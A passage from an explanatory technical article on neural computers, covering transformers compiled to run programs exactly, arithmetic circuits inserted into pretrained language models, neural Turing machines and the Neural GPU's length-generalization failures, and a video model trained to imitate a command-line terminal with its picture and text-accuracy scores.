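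Programs also write to the same address repeatedly, and a read should return only the latest value. The formula alone doesn't ensure this, because all entries for one address have the same key and so tie. An implementation needs a way to break the tie, such as a small bonus for later entries that always stays below 1, which requires more precision.

### Searching the trace in logarithmic time

An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so each step takes longer as the trace grows. If the keys are two-dimensional, each key is a point on a plane, the query is a direction, and the best match is the point farthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points, so the search can skip the keys inside it.

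Along the relevant part of the outline, the score rises to a single peak and then falls. A search can compare two neighbouring points to find which way the score is rising, then discard the points on the other side. For a million keys, about 20 comparisons replace a million. Over a run of a million tokens, each head makes about 20 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. The software that runs the network updates the outline as new tokens arrive, so this part of the speed comes from the software, not the weights. Tzamos notes that the method extends to three dimensions but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that.

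### What Percepta reported and released

The published network is tiny, with seven layers and 36 numbers per token divided among 18 heads, which gives about 63,500 weights in the layers. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and runs of millions of steps without error. The main demonstration is a Sudoku solver written as a normal program and compiled to WebAssembly. The network solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, and Tzamos reports 100% accuracy on benchmarks where learned solvers fail on the hard cases. He argues that this accuracy does not depend on the benchmark, because if the solver is correct, so is the network's execution of it. That holds as long as the interpreter has no bugs and the addresses stay within the range where the number format can distinguish them.

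Percepta calculated the network's weights and did not train it on examples. Readers disagreed about this, partly because the post says that "the model learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights", then mentions in the next sentence the compilation machinery that generated those weights. The code, which Percepta later released under an open licence as transformer-vm, confirms that the weights were compiled. Its description reads "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". *mlx-transformer-vm*, an unfinished port by an outside programmer, lists the original's components, including a scheduler that assigns operations to layers and an "analytical weight construction".

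Before the code came out, Oskar Austegard, a software architect with no background in machine learning, asked an AI agent to test the claims. The agent rebuilt the design from the blog post in about a day and a half and described the result in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* on austegard.com. The first complete version had 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights. It ran short programs, such as Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, and its traces matched a conventional interpreter's token for token in every test.

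The faster lookup also worked, with a 35-fold speed-up at 50,000 stored entries. However, according to austegard.com, describing it in terms of convex hulls is slightly misleading. Keys of the form (2i, −i²) all lie on a parabola, so they are all on the hull, and the speed-up comes from the scores having a single peak. According to the project's code page, *llm-as-computer*, a later version has 55 instructions and runs 1.2 million steps in 561 milliseconds in Python.

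This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that Percepta's full interpreter does, since the agent did not test it. Another rebuild, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, uses the same keys but calculates some of the position information outside the network, separately for each program before the run. Its weights alone therefore do not make it universally programmable.

### Exact circuits inside pretrained language models

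Percepta's network can only run programs. Later in 2026, several projects added compiled circuits to language models that can already converse. This is harder than compiling a network from scratch, partly because layer normalization rescales each token's numbers by a factor that depends on all of them. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that this factor varies more than 250-fold, so a circuit that stores a 7 could read back 0.1 in one sentence and 25 in another.

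Sah's solution is to store a reference value r next to each value v. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so v/r stays the same. A transformer layer has no division operation, but the layers in these models multiply one value by a smooth function of another, SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Sah uses the identity

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘv) du = v/r

where u runs over all numbers. The compiler replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen units. It also adds new places to each token's list of numbers, 1,140 of them next to the original 2,560 in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. The original weights don't use these places, and a correction keeps the extra numbers from disturbing the rescaling of the old ones. When Sah left out that correction in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, its score on a test of science questions fell from 93% to 38.5%.

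The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products, but do not divide. Sah tested them on 1,200 problems. The first number in the reply was right 97.1% of the time for Granite, up from 15.7% for the original model, and 99.5% of the time for Qwen, up from 47.3%. The digits computed by the circuit itself were right in every case when it used 32-bit arithmetic, but the 16-bit format in which such models normally run sometimes corrupted a carry in Granite.

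Sah compares the circuits with fine-tuning on 12,800 arithmetic examples, which reached 42.2% on Granite and 61.7% on Qwen. This baseline is weak because Qwen scored 73.7% on these problems before fine-tuning, so the training made it worse. A better training run might score much higher. The other baseline, a small program that recognises arithmetic and passes it to Python, scored 100% on Granite without changing any weights.

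The circuits did little damage to the models' other abilities. Across 4,392 reasoning and reading questions, accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% in Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% in Qwen. The circuits also stayed inactive on all 11,134 texts that Sah used to check for false alarms. With the circuits, the models needed more memory (7.9 GiB instead of 6.8 for Granite) and took roughly 50% longer to read a 512-token prompt.

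An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit per token, while Granite normally handles numbers in chunks of up to three digits. On the 60 school mathematics problems in this test, the model's score dropped from 68.3% to 36.7%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly but Granite had misread the digits. An exact component therefore doesn't make the whole system exact if a learned component has to interpret its output.

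### A language model compiled into another

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer as a 32-bit processor compiled into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. A second version, QwenPU, adds a unit for working on many numbers at once and can run stories260K, a small story-writing language model, as a C program. Qwen3.5-4B has to generate about 25,000 tokens to carry out the instructions that produce a single character of the story.

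To avoid this overhead, Chawla and Dhiman compiled the story model directly into the layers of a larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, instead of compiling a processor to run it. The difficulty is again precision, because the larger model uses a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number only from −256 to 256, while the sums inside a normal network go outside that range and aren't limited to whole numbers.

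They therefore trained the story model under restrictions. Its weights are small whole numbers, and each hidden unit outputs 1 if its sum z reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary units can reproduce this exactly:

max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ)

For a threshold of 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. The designers also limited how far each sum can vary, so that every intermediate value stays within the exact range.

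After training, the compiler turns the story model into 40 layers and places them in front of the larger model's 24. The combined model produces one character per token. In test runs of 300 characters, its output was identical to the separate story model's. The larger model's behaviour hardly changed. It gave the same 32-token continuation as before on 15 of 16 prompts. In a second build, where the larger model had 4 billion parameters, only 11 of 16 continuations were the same.

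The restrictions made the story model worse at predicting text. It needs 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, against 0.894 for stories260K (lower is better), and its stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. The combined model also takes up 18.1 GB, although the larger model's original weights would fit into about 1.6 GB. Chawla and Dhiman say they have not shown any advantage over running a small separate model.

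*LM²* comes closest of these projects to a learned machine that computes exactly, though it is exact in a narrower sense than a Sudoku solver. Its compiled layers faithfully reproduce what the story model learned, including its mistakes. If a network trained this way on arithmetic learned a rule that fails on long numbers, the compiled version would fail on the same numbers.

### Why not call an ordinary interpreter?

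Language models can already write a program and have other software run it, which gives exact results with much less computation. Percepta's system generates 30,000 tokens per second, or 6,000 instructions per second at five tokens per instruction. At that speed, a million instructions take almost three minutes, while a processor finishes them within a millisecond. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026), one commenter argued that a real processor will always be faster than a neural network imitating one. Another asked what problem moving the interpreter inside the model solves, since the tool was already part of the overall system.

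Tzamos replies in the post that an external tool is opaque because the model hands over control and gets back an answer, whereas a built-in interpreter writes every intermediate step into the text, where the model can read it. He compares tool use to travelling by aeroplane, which doesn't give humans the ability to fly. But transparency isn't a strong reason to build the interpreter in, because an ordinary interpreter can also print a trace, which the software around the model could paste into the text. Sah's circuits and *LM²* don't need a separate interpreter or service, which may be useful on a device with no network connection, but a Python interpreter or a small specialist model can run on the same device.

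A more interesting reply is that the whole process remains differentiable, so training signals could pass through the computation, according to a passage from Percepta's post quoted by a commenter in u1hcw9nx's thread. A larger network might then learn when and how to use the built-in computer. austegard.com suggests that the value of the approach probably depends on this.

Hard attention gives gradient descent almost no signal. If the query in the five-address example moves from 3 to 3.1, address 3 still wins and the network returns the same value. The rate of change is therefore zero, which does not indicate which way to adjust the query. Another participant in the thread raised this objection and added that the usual workaround, substituting an artificial gradient, would lose the speed advantage in the backward calculation that training needs. Tzamos suggests blending the few best matches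 instead of taking only the best, which would restore a gradient. But blended values are not exact unless the best match gets nearly all the weight, and then the gradient almost disappears again. Percepta has proposed training large models with such heads but has not yet shown that a model can learn through the interpreter.

The objection seems right for now when a language model has access to tools. A neural computer is different because Zhuge and colleagues rule out handing the work to another system. Compiled circuits could give it reliable arithmetic and addressable memory, but they would also bring back conventional programs, which someone has to write and which are as brittle inside a network as outside it. The advantages Zhuge and colleagues hope for, such as learning a routine from a demonstration, would have to come from the trained parts.

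### An attempt to train the same machine

Compiled networks show that a transformer of practical size can perform exact computation, which the proofs alone did not establish. Like the proofs, they leave open whether training would find such weights. Austegard's agent also tried to find them by training, after losing track of the fact that Percepta's claim was about compilation.

The agent trained a transformer on execution traces. At first it produced no perfect traces, but with a curriculum that started from easier programs, it got 39 out of 50 right. To find the cause of the remaining errors, the agent broke the instructions into smaller operations. The network could fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly but could not reliably add them, austegard.com reports. Attention had learned the lookup, while the feed-forward layers struggled to learn addition alongside their other tasks. When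 the agent went back to calculating the weights instead of training them, the programs ran correctly.

This was one small experiment on a machine without a graphics processor, and the network might have learned to add with longer or better-designed training. Getting 39 of 50 traces perfect would be promising for a language model, but a processor with that score would be useless. The compiled version shows that the transformer design did not make these errors unavoidable.

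## Experiments that train networks to run algorithms

Austegard's agent repeated, on a small scale, an experiment that researchers have run in many forms since 2014. They give a network examples of what an algorithm does and use gradient descent to search for weights that reproduce them. Copying, sorting and arithmetic are popular tasks because the right answer is well defined for inputs of any size and easy to check. Researchers usually train on short inputs and test on longer ones, since a network that has learned the algorithm should work at any length. Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs or runs longer than any in training, and a neural computer would need it for long sessions.

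### The neural Turing machine

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a trained network, the controller, to a separate memory. The memory is a table of 128 locations, each holding a list of 20 numbers. At each step, the controller takes an input and what it last read from memory, then produces an output and the settings for a read head and a write head.

A processor reads from one address. The neural Turing machine's read head gives every location i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the contents M(i):

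r = Σ w(i) · M(i)

Writing is just as soft. The controller supplies a list e of what to erase and a list a of what to add, and every location changes in proportion to its weight:

M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

If the head writes a 0 to a location that holds a 1 but gives that location a weight of only 0.9, about 0.1 of the old value remains.

This blur makes the machine trainable. Moving a little weight from location 4 to location 5 changes the weighted average slightly, and the derivative shows which direction lowers the error. A head that picked exactly one location, as Percepta's hard attention does, would give gradient descent almost no signal.

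The head computes its weights in four stages. First, it compares a key from the controller with every location and gives the most weight to the closest matches, which is called addressing by content. A gate then mixes this weighting with the one from the previous step. Next, the head can shift the whole weighting one location forwards or backwards. This is called addressing by location, and it lets the head step through a list regardless of what the list contains. Finally, it sharpens the weighting by raising each weight to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

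Sharpening is needed because errors in the shift accumulate. Suppose each shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended location and 0.1 on each of its neighbours. Without sharpening, the intended location would hold only about 20% of the weight after 20 shifts. Squaring the three weights after a shift, then rescaling them to sum to 1, puts 97% of the weight back on the intended location.

In the main test, the neural Turing machine received a sequence of random 8-bit patterns and had to reproduce it from memory. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of 1 to 20 patterns. It copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes, whereas an LSTM without the extra memory deteriorated quickly beyond 20. At length 120, the neural Turing machine made a few small errors and one large one. It output one pattern twice, so every later pattern came one place late. Graves and colleagues describe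 the result as subjectively close to a correct copy, but a computer file copied this way would be corrupted.

The memory traces suggest that the network had found a sensible procedure, writing each pattern to the next location, then returning to the start and reading the locations back in order. It was less successful at counting. After training with up to ten repetitions of a sequence, it could keep repeating the sequence past that number, but it produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Aleš (2016) later improved the original design's predictions and reported highly accurate copies of sequences six times as long as those used in training.

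### The differentiable neural computer

Two years later, *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) presented a successor with better memory management, the differentiable neural computer. It records how much each location is in use, writes new data to free locations and can release a location after reading it. It also keeps a table of links that records the order in which it wrote to locations, so it can retrieve a sequence in order even if the parts are scattered. Users can give a trained machine a larger memory without retraining it.

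Researchers at DeepMind trained the differentiable neural computer, a neural network with external memory, on randomly generated networks of points and labelled connections, then tested it without retraining on part of the London Underground map. It reached the right answer 98.8% of the time when given a starting station and seven directions to follow. Accuracy fell to 55.3% when it had to find a shortest route of four steps itself, a task that a textbook search program always gets right. On an invented family tree, it identified relations such as a maternal great-uncle in 81.8% of cases. The external memory clearly helped, since the best LSTM, which had none, reached only 37% on the easiest level of the route-following task after almost two million examples.

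The machine was also tested on bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, such as where the football is after John picks it up in the playground. A single trained machine had an average error rate of 3.8% across 20 question types, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system trained on all types together.

In a block puzzle, a differentiable neural computer stored several goals in memory and carried out one of them on command. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) compares these goals to subroutines. Storing them is somewhat like installing a program through the input while the weights stay fixed, though each goal was only a list of which blocks should end up next to each other.

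People rarely used these designs afterwards, largely because they were slow and hard to train. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel during training, and the error signal must pass back through all of them. Soft reading also touches the whole memory at every step. The table of links makes this worse because it has an entry for every pair of locations, or a trillion entries for a million locations. Programmers who rebuilt the neural Turing machine reported slow learning and training runs that failed when gradients became undefined. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept the soft lookup by content but could process all positions of a training sequence at once.

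### The Neural GPU

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) had already tried to solve the speed problem with a parallel design. Their Neural GPU writes the entire input into a grid of cells, each holding 24 numbers. At every step, all cells update at once using the same weights, and each cell's new value depends only on the current values of that cell and its neighbours. The number of steps equals the length of the input, so longer inputs get more computation. The network has only about 30,000 weights.

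Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The table gives the share of additions in which every bit of the answer was right. The stack network in the table is a recurrent network with a learned stack.

| Length of each number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
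| 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also scored 100% on multiplication at every length up to 2,000 bits. These results came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random starting values. Usually only a few of them produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits. But Kaiser and Sutskever found no error in the best networks at a hundred times the training length, so it was reasonable to think that these networks had learned to add and multiply.

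Sutskever also helped show that this was premature. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained networks that got more than 99% of long random additions right, then tested them on additions with long carries. A carry is the 1 that moves to the next column when a column's sum is too large. In the binary sum 01111 + 00001 = 10000, it starts in the rightmost column and passes through the next three to reach the leftmost. The networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns.

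### Why random tests miss long carries

A carry starts in a given column if both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4 when the bits are random. It passes through the next column only if exactly one of that column's two bits is 1, which has probability 1/2. (If both are 0, the carry stops there. If both are 1, that column produces a carry whatever arrives from the right, so the earlier carry no longer matters.) The probability that a carry starts in a given column and runs through at least the next k is therefore

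(1/4) · (1/2)ᵏ

A number with n bits has n − k columns where such a carry could start. Multiplying the two gives the average number of these carries in one random addition.

| Carry runs through at least | In 20-bit additions | In 2,000-bit additions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 further columns | one in 9 additions | 16 per addition |
| 10 further columns | one in 410 | one in 2 |
| 15 further columns | one in 26,000 | one in 66 |
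| 20 further columns | impossible | one in 2,100 |
| 30 further columns | impossible | one in 2.2 million |

A thousand random 2,000-bit additions have about a 62% chance of including no carry that runs through 20 or more columns past the one where it starts. A network that gets every such carry wrong could therefore easily get a perfect score. Testing on longer numbers hardly helps, because the number of places where a carry can start grows only in proportion to the length of the numbers, while the chance that a carry runs a given distance halves with each column added to that distance.

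The numbers in ordinary programs, however, are not random. A processor with 64-bit numbers computes 5 − 3 by adding 5 to the binary code for −3, which begins with a long row of 1s. One carry in this addition runs through 61 columns. A neural computer that added like the Neural GPU could pass a very large test on random numbers and then fail on simple subtractions.

Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so Price and colleagues could include carries of length 20 at most. The resulting networks usually handled those but failed at length 30.

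They also trained the same network for decimal addition from 1,121 different random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that it would take about 200 million training runs to find a network that handles carries of 1,000 digits.

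Networks trained to multiply also made errors on small numbers with leading zeros. One network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1% got 2 × 2 right, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. A randomly chosen network failed on 38 of the 100 possible products of single digits written this way. These errors differed from network to network, so averaging several networks removed them, but all the networks failed on long carries. Small numbers with many leading zeros are very common in real computers, which store a 2 in a 64-bit slot as 62 zeros followed by 10.

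### Remembering one bit

Transformers can make errors similar to those of the Neural GPU, an old design, on an even simpler task. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks to keep track of a single bit. A "write" instruction stores a bit, an "ignore" instruction comes with a bit that has no effect, and at a "read" instruction the network must return the last bit written. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

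The training sequences had 256 instructions, of which about 10% were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. The test sequences had the same length but different proportions. Sparse test sequences had 98% ignores and only 1% writes, so the network often had to remember a bit for a long time. The probability that 100 consecutive instructions include no write is about one in 38,000 under the training proportions but 37% under the sparse ones. Dense test sequences had only 10% ignores, so the bit changed frequently.

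Transformers could appear perfect on new sequences with the same proportions as the training data, but they made sporadic errors on both sparse and dense sequences. The error rate varied between training runs and fluctuated within a run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples made no errors in any of 100 runs.

One likely cause is that attention spreads out over long sequences. Suppose the correct position has a match score 8 higher than every other position. With 10 other positions, it gets 99.7% of the attention weight. With 511, it gets 85%, and with 10,000, only 23%. But this doesn't explain the errors on dense sequences, where the last write is usually close but the network has to distinguish it from many earlier ones. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to concentrate their attention, the error rate fell by about a factor of ten, but some networks then concentrated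 on the wrong write.

The team trained 10,625 transformers. Larger networks and longer training helped a little, and some changes to the training method helped a lot, but only training on the rare kinds of sequence came close to eliminating the errors. Even then, just 6 of 25 networks made no error that the researchers could detect.

The LSTM succeeded on this task but failed the copy task, which needs a different kind of memory. A recurrent network can hold one bit by leaving a number unchanged until the next write, but copying 120 patterns of 8 bits means keeping 960 bits in order in a state of fixed size. A neural computer needs both kinds of memory, since its runtime state must preserve a setting for hours and also hold whole files. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks might fail over gaps much longer than those tested.

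### Why training tends to stop at the training range

Training compares rules only by their error on the training examples, and a rule that works for short inputs can have almost the same error as the general algorithm. Suppose a network calculates each bit of a sum from that column and the 10 columns to its right, ignoring any carry from further away. It gets about one in 410 random 20-bit additions wrong. With 15 columns, it gets one in 26,000 wrong. Gradient descent follows the average error over many examples, so the signal to extend the rule further almost disappears as the rule improves, and there is no signal for carries longer than the training numbers.

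Small numerical errors have a similar effect. If a unit stores a 1 but keeps only 99% of its value at each step, the value after 20 steps is 0.82, which the rest of the network can still treat as a 1. After 69 steps, it has fallen below one half. Training on 20-step runs does little to favor a factor of exactly 1 over 0.99, but only the exact factor works for runs of every length.

Kaiser and Sutskever made exact storage easier by stretching the range of the gates that control how much of the old state survives, so that a gate could reach exactly 0 or 1. They found that this helped slightly. Price and colleagues later tested 13 tasks and found that limiting another function's values to a fixed range raised the share of small networks that generalised to long inputs from 29% to 41%.

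The training data don't seem to settle which rule a network learns. The 1,121 addition networks all trained on the same task, yet some failed at 7 digits and one worked up to 112. Differences in the random starting values and the order of the examples were enough to cause this variation. Musat's result suggests that a penalty on large weights should favour the general rule, but training may not reach the weights that the result describes.

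### What extends the range

Experiments up to 2026 suggest that several changes help, though how much depends on the task. The simplest is training on rare cases, but the designer must know which cases are rare and important, and the improvement may not extend beyond the longest training example, as the Neural GPU's results on carries show.

The way a network represents position also matters. Graves and colleagues found in 2014 that the neural Turing machine needed moves relative to its previous location to step through long sequences. In the flip-flop experiments, position codes that stayed fixed during training helped most on dense sequences. The best representation depends on the task. Price and colleagues found that lining up the digits of the two numbers made addition easier for the Neural GPU to learn but multiplication harder.

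Another approach is to train on execution traces, so that the network learns each intermediate step as well as the final answer. Each step can then be as short as those in training, even if the whole run is longer. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this led to robust learning on long synthetic sequences, though they expect that memory errors may still occur within a single step. The network that Austegard's agent trained also made its addition errors within single steps.

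Repeating the same learned operation is probably the most direct way to handle longer computations. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, where they trained a network that develops its own small programming language. An inductor takes a few pairs of inputs and outputs and infers a program, written as a series of symbols whose meanings are learned rather than specified in advance. An interpreter then executes the symbols one at a time, always with the same weights.

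In one test, the network had to shift lists of 20 items to the left. It trained on shifts of one to five places and learned to use symbol 231 for a shift of one place and symbol 476 for a shift of two. Macfarlane and colleagues then gave it examples of shifts of six to ten places. The inductor's first program was never right. They then used gradient descent to adjust the program until it fitted the examples, leaving the interpreter's weights unchanged, and accuracy rose to 99%. For a shift of eight places, the search found a program with four 231s and two 476s.

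The inductor therefore had the usual problem of being limited to its training range, while the interpreter could run longer programs than those it was trained on. Removing the repeated execution, or allowing the symbols to blend freely, reduced accuracy on new kinds of task from 97% to between 1% and 5%. In another test, the network learned individual operations and then combined them correctly in 91% of cases.

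This is a small working example of a proposal by Zhuge and colleagues that users could program a neural computer by numerically optimising its memory. The example is limited because the lists always had the same length and only the programs became longer. The search also adds considerable computation to every new task.

The learned language has no symbols that take a number, such as "shift by k", and no conditional branches. It therefore cannot express an instruction like "repeat until the list is empty", which lets a short ordinary program handle a list of any length.

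## Video models trained to act as a command-line terminal

CLIGen, the terminal prototype built by Zhuge and colleagues, learned from recordings of people and scripts using a command line, whereas most networks in the last section learned tasks with one right answer, such as a sum. A command-line terminal is a window in which the user types commands and the computer responds with text. It is a good first test for a neural computer because almost everything on the screen is text, which anyone can compare character by character with a real machine's output.

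CLIGen generates a video clip of about five seconds from one picture of a terminal and a written description, or caption. It adapts Wan2.1, an openly available video model from Alibaba that people normally use to generate film scenes.

### How the video model works

Wan2.1 is a latent video diffusion model. It generates a compressed version of the video, called the latents, and converts it to pixels only at the end. An encoder compresses video by replacing each block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, which holds 768 colour values, with 16 numbers. A decoder turns the latents back into pixels. Together they form a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained to compress videos and reconstruct them as accurately as possible.

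A transformer generates new latents by removing noise. During training, the software takes the latents z of a real clip and mixes them with random noise ε:

zₛ = (1 − s)·z + s·ε

Here s runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The transformer receives the mixture, s and the caption, and predicts the difference ε − z. To generate a clip, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a small part of the predicted difference at each step until s reaches 0.

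Suppose one latent should be 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.2. The correct prediction is the noise minus the latent, −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, and subtracting half of that from 0.2 gives 0.8 again. Real predictions are less accurate, especially at the start, when the mixture contains almost no information about the clip, so the software takes many small steps, with a new prediction at each one. The training loss is the average squared error of these predictions, with no separate term for whether the text on the screen is correct.

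### Treating the latents as a runtime state

Zhuge and colleagues turned Wan2.1 into a terminal by keeping its design for animating a still picture and training it further on terminal recordings. The VAE encodes the first frame, which then enters the transformer along with the noise. Two other networks convert the caption and the first frame into lists of numbers that the transformer uses through attention.

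The latents correspond loosely to the runtime state h in their definition, the transformer to the update function F, and the decoder to G. In the definition, each state follows from the one before, but CLIGen keeps Wan2.1's standard procedure, which removes the noise from all of a clip's latents together. The caption also describes the whole clip in advance.

The state is also lost when the clip ends. The simplest way to continue would be to start a new clip from the last frame, but a file the user created earlier would then remain only if its name were still on the screen or in the caption.

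Generating the whole clip at once also limits what CLIGen could compute. The model runs a fixed number of denoising steps, each with a fixed number of layers, so the whole clip is subject to the same limits as a single pass through a transformer. Those limits generally rule out long chains of dependent steps. They don't explain errors in arithmetic, because adding and multiplying whole numbers are both within them.

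### The recordings

Zhuge and colleagues built two datasets and trained a separate model on each. The larger dataset, CLIGen (General), comes from public recordings made with asciinema, a tool that stores the text and colour codes a terminal receives, with their timing. They replayed the recordings, filtered out sensitive strings and cut the video into 823,989 clips of about five seconds each, totalling roughly 1,100 hours. They extended short clips by repeating the last frame and shortened long ones by dropping frames at regular intervals.

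The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the captions from the recorded text and keystrokes, so they often include what the computer printed as well as what the user typed. One sample clip shows the command "date", and its caption gives the exact date and time shown on the screen. In such cases the video model doesn't have to work out what the command does.

The smaller dataset, CLIGen (Clean), comes from scripts that type commands into isolated software environments with fixed fonts and colours. The team wrote about 250,000 scripts and kept about 128,000 (51%). About 78,000 of these cover everyday tasks such as installing packages and searching logs, and 50,000 do mathematics in Python. The captions come directly from the scripts and list the keystrokes, for example "Type python; Enter".

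Training took about 15,000 processor-hours on the general dataset and about 7,000 on the clean one, using Nvidia's H100 data-centre graphics processors. The larger run would take around ten days on 64 H100s.

The team also tried to collect screen recordings from the web. They gave up because of privacy and copyright risks and because the videos needed heavy filtering. Faces, edits and varying fonts made the text hard to extract. This weakens their argument that neural computers have an almost unlimited supply of training data, since few of the many screen recordings people make are ready to use.

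### Scores for the picture

Zhuge and colleagues measure picture quality with two standard scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends on the average squared difference between the pixels of two pictures, MSE:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The value 255 is the highest brightness a pixel can have. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher values are better. Each increase of 20 dB means the typical error per pixel is ten times smaller.

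The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two pictures. If μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two patches, then

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole picture is the average over its patches. Two blank patches of the same colour also score 1, so a mostly empty screen gets a high score almost regardless of its text.

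The first experiment tested only whether the encoder and decoder keep text legible. With 13-pixel type, the reconstructed frames had a PSNR of 40.77 dB and an SSIM of 0.989, or a typical error of about 2 brightness levels out of 255. With 6-pixel type, the letters were visibly blurred, but both scores stayed high because they mostly reflected the background. The letters probably blurred because each block of 8 by 8 pixels then covers about two letters, and 16 numbers have to encode both letters over four frames.

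The 40.8 dB comes from a test in which the encoder received the correct picture and the decoder only had to restore it, although *When Neural Networks Learn to Pretend They're a Computer* (2026), a blog post on yage.ai, cites it as the prototype's rendering quality. The clips that CLIGen generated for the caption experiment, in which the researchers described the same sessions in three styles, scored much lower.

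| Caption style | Average length | PSNR | Typical pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: a general summary | 55 words | 21.90 dB | 20 levels | 0.813 |
| Regular: the main commands and outputs | 52 words | 23.63 dB | 17 levels | 0.843 |
| Detailed: exact text, colours and formatting | 76 words | 26.89 dB | 12 levels | 0.867 |

Regular captions are slightly shorter than semantic ones and still do better, so the improvement doesn't come from length alone. Literal wording helps because it specifies which characters to draw. The experiment therefore shows that CLIGen can use text from its prompt, but not that it can predict what a command will print.

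Neither score is suited to detecting a wrong character. Suppose a 640 by 384 pixel terminal image is perfect except for one digit, which differs from the right one in 30 pixels, each by the full 255 levels. The PSNR is still 39 dB, far above anything in the table, even though that digit may be all that matters to someone reading a bank balance.

The training results give another reason for caution. On the clean dataset, PSNR and SSIM stopped improving after about 25,000 steps, and continuing to 460,000 steps brought little gain or even a slight decline. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors come from glitches and sudden screen changes in the recordings, and that better data would therefore help more than longer training. But the text on the screen kept improving well after the two scores levelled off.

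### How much of the text is right

To measure text accuracy, the researchers took up to five frames from each generated clip and the matching frames from the real recording, then ran both through Tesseract, a program that reads text from images. Character accuracy is 1 − d/n, or 0 if that is negative, where n is the number of characters in the real text and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Exact-line accuracy is the share of real lines that appear with identical text at the same line number in the generated frame.

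If the real line is "total 12" and the model draws "total 72", one of eight characters is wrong, so character accuracy is 0.875, but the line doesn't count as an exact match.

| Training steps | Character accuracy | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 30,000 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 60,000 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

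The share of lines the model reproduced exactly more than doubled between 20,000 and 60,000 training steps, while PSNR and SSIM barely changed after 25,000. Stopping training at that point would have left the model much less accurate at writing text.

The errors also seem to come in clusters. If each character independently had a 54% chance of being right, a ten-character line would be entirely right only 0.2% of the time. The actual rate is 31%, so some lines are probably perfect and others very poor.

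If a user listed a folder of ten files, about three lines would be right at the average rate, and nothing on the screen would show which three. The user couldn't safely copy a file name, version number or network address from the terminal. A wrong letter matters more in a command than in ordinary text, because it usually makes the command fail or act on a different file.

The figure of 0.31 is a rough guide that could understate or overstate CLIGen's ability. It counts a correct line as wrong if the line appears one row too low. It also includes the commands that the user typed, which CLIGen can copy from the caption. One script types "uname -s", which prints the name of the operating system, several times in a row. The caption contains the command, but CLIGen has to supply the reply itself. Scoring the replies separately would better measure whether CLIGen works as a computer, and that score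 might well be lower.

### Recorded sessions and live users

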